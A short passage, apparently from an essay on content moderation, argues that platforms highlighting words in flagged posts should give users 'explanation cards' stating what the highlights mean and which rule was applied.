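A platform that shows users highlighted words should state what they can conclude from them. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which make the provider responsible for interpreting the explanation. Their examples are for loans and medicine, but a card for a post could be short: "These words raised the score. We tested the post without each of them, and it would still have been flagged." That test requires running the classifier once per highlighted word. The user would still need to know which rule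 the platform applied and why. A weight of 0.4 gives them no claim to dispute, whereas someone told that they endorsed an insult can reply that they quoted it to criticise it.
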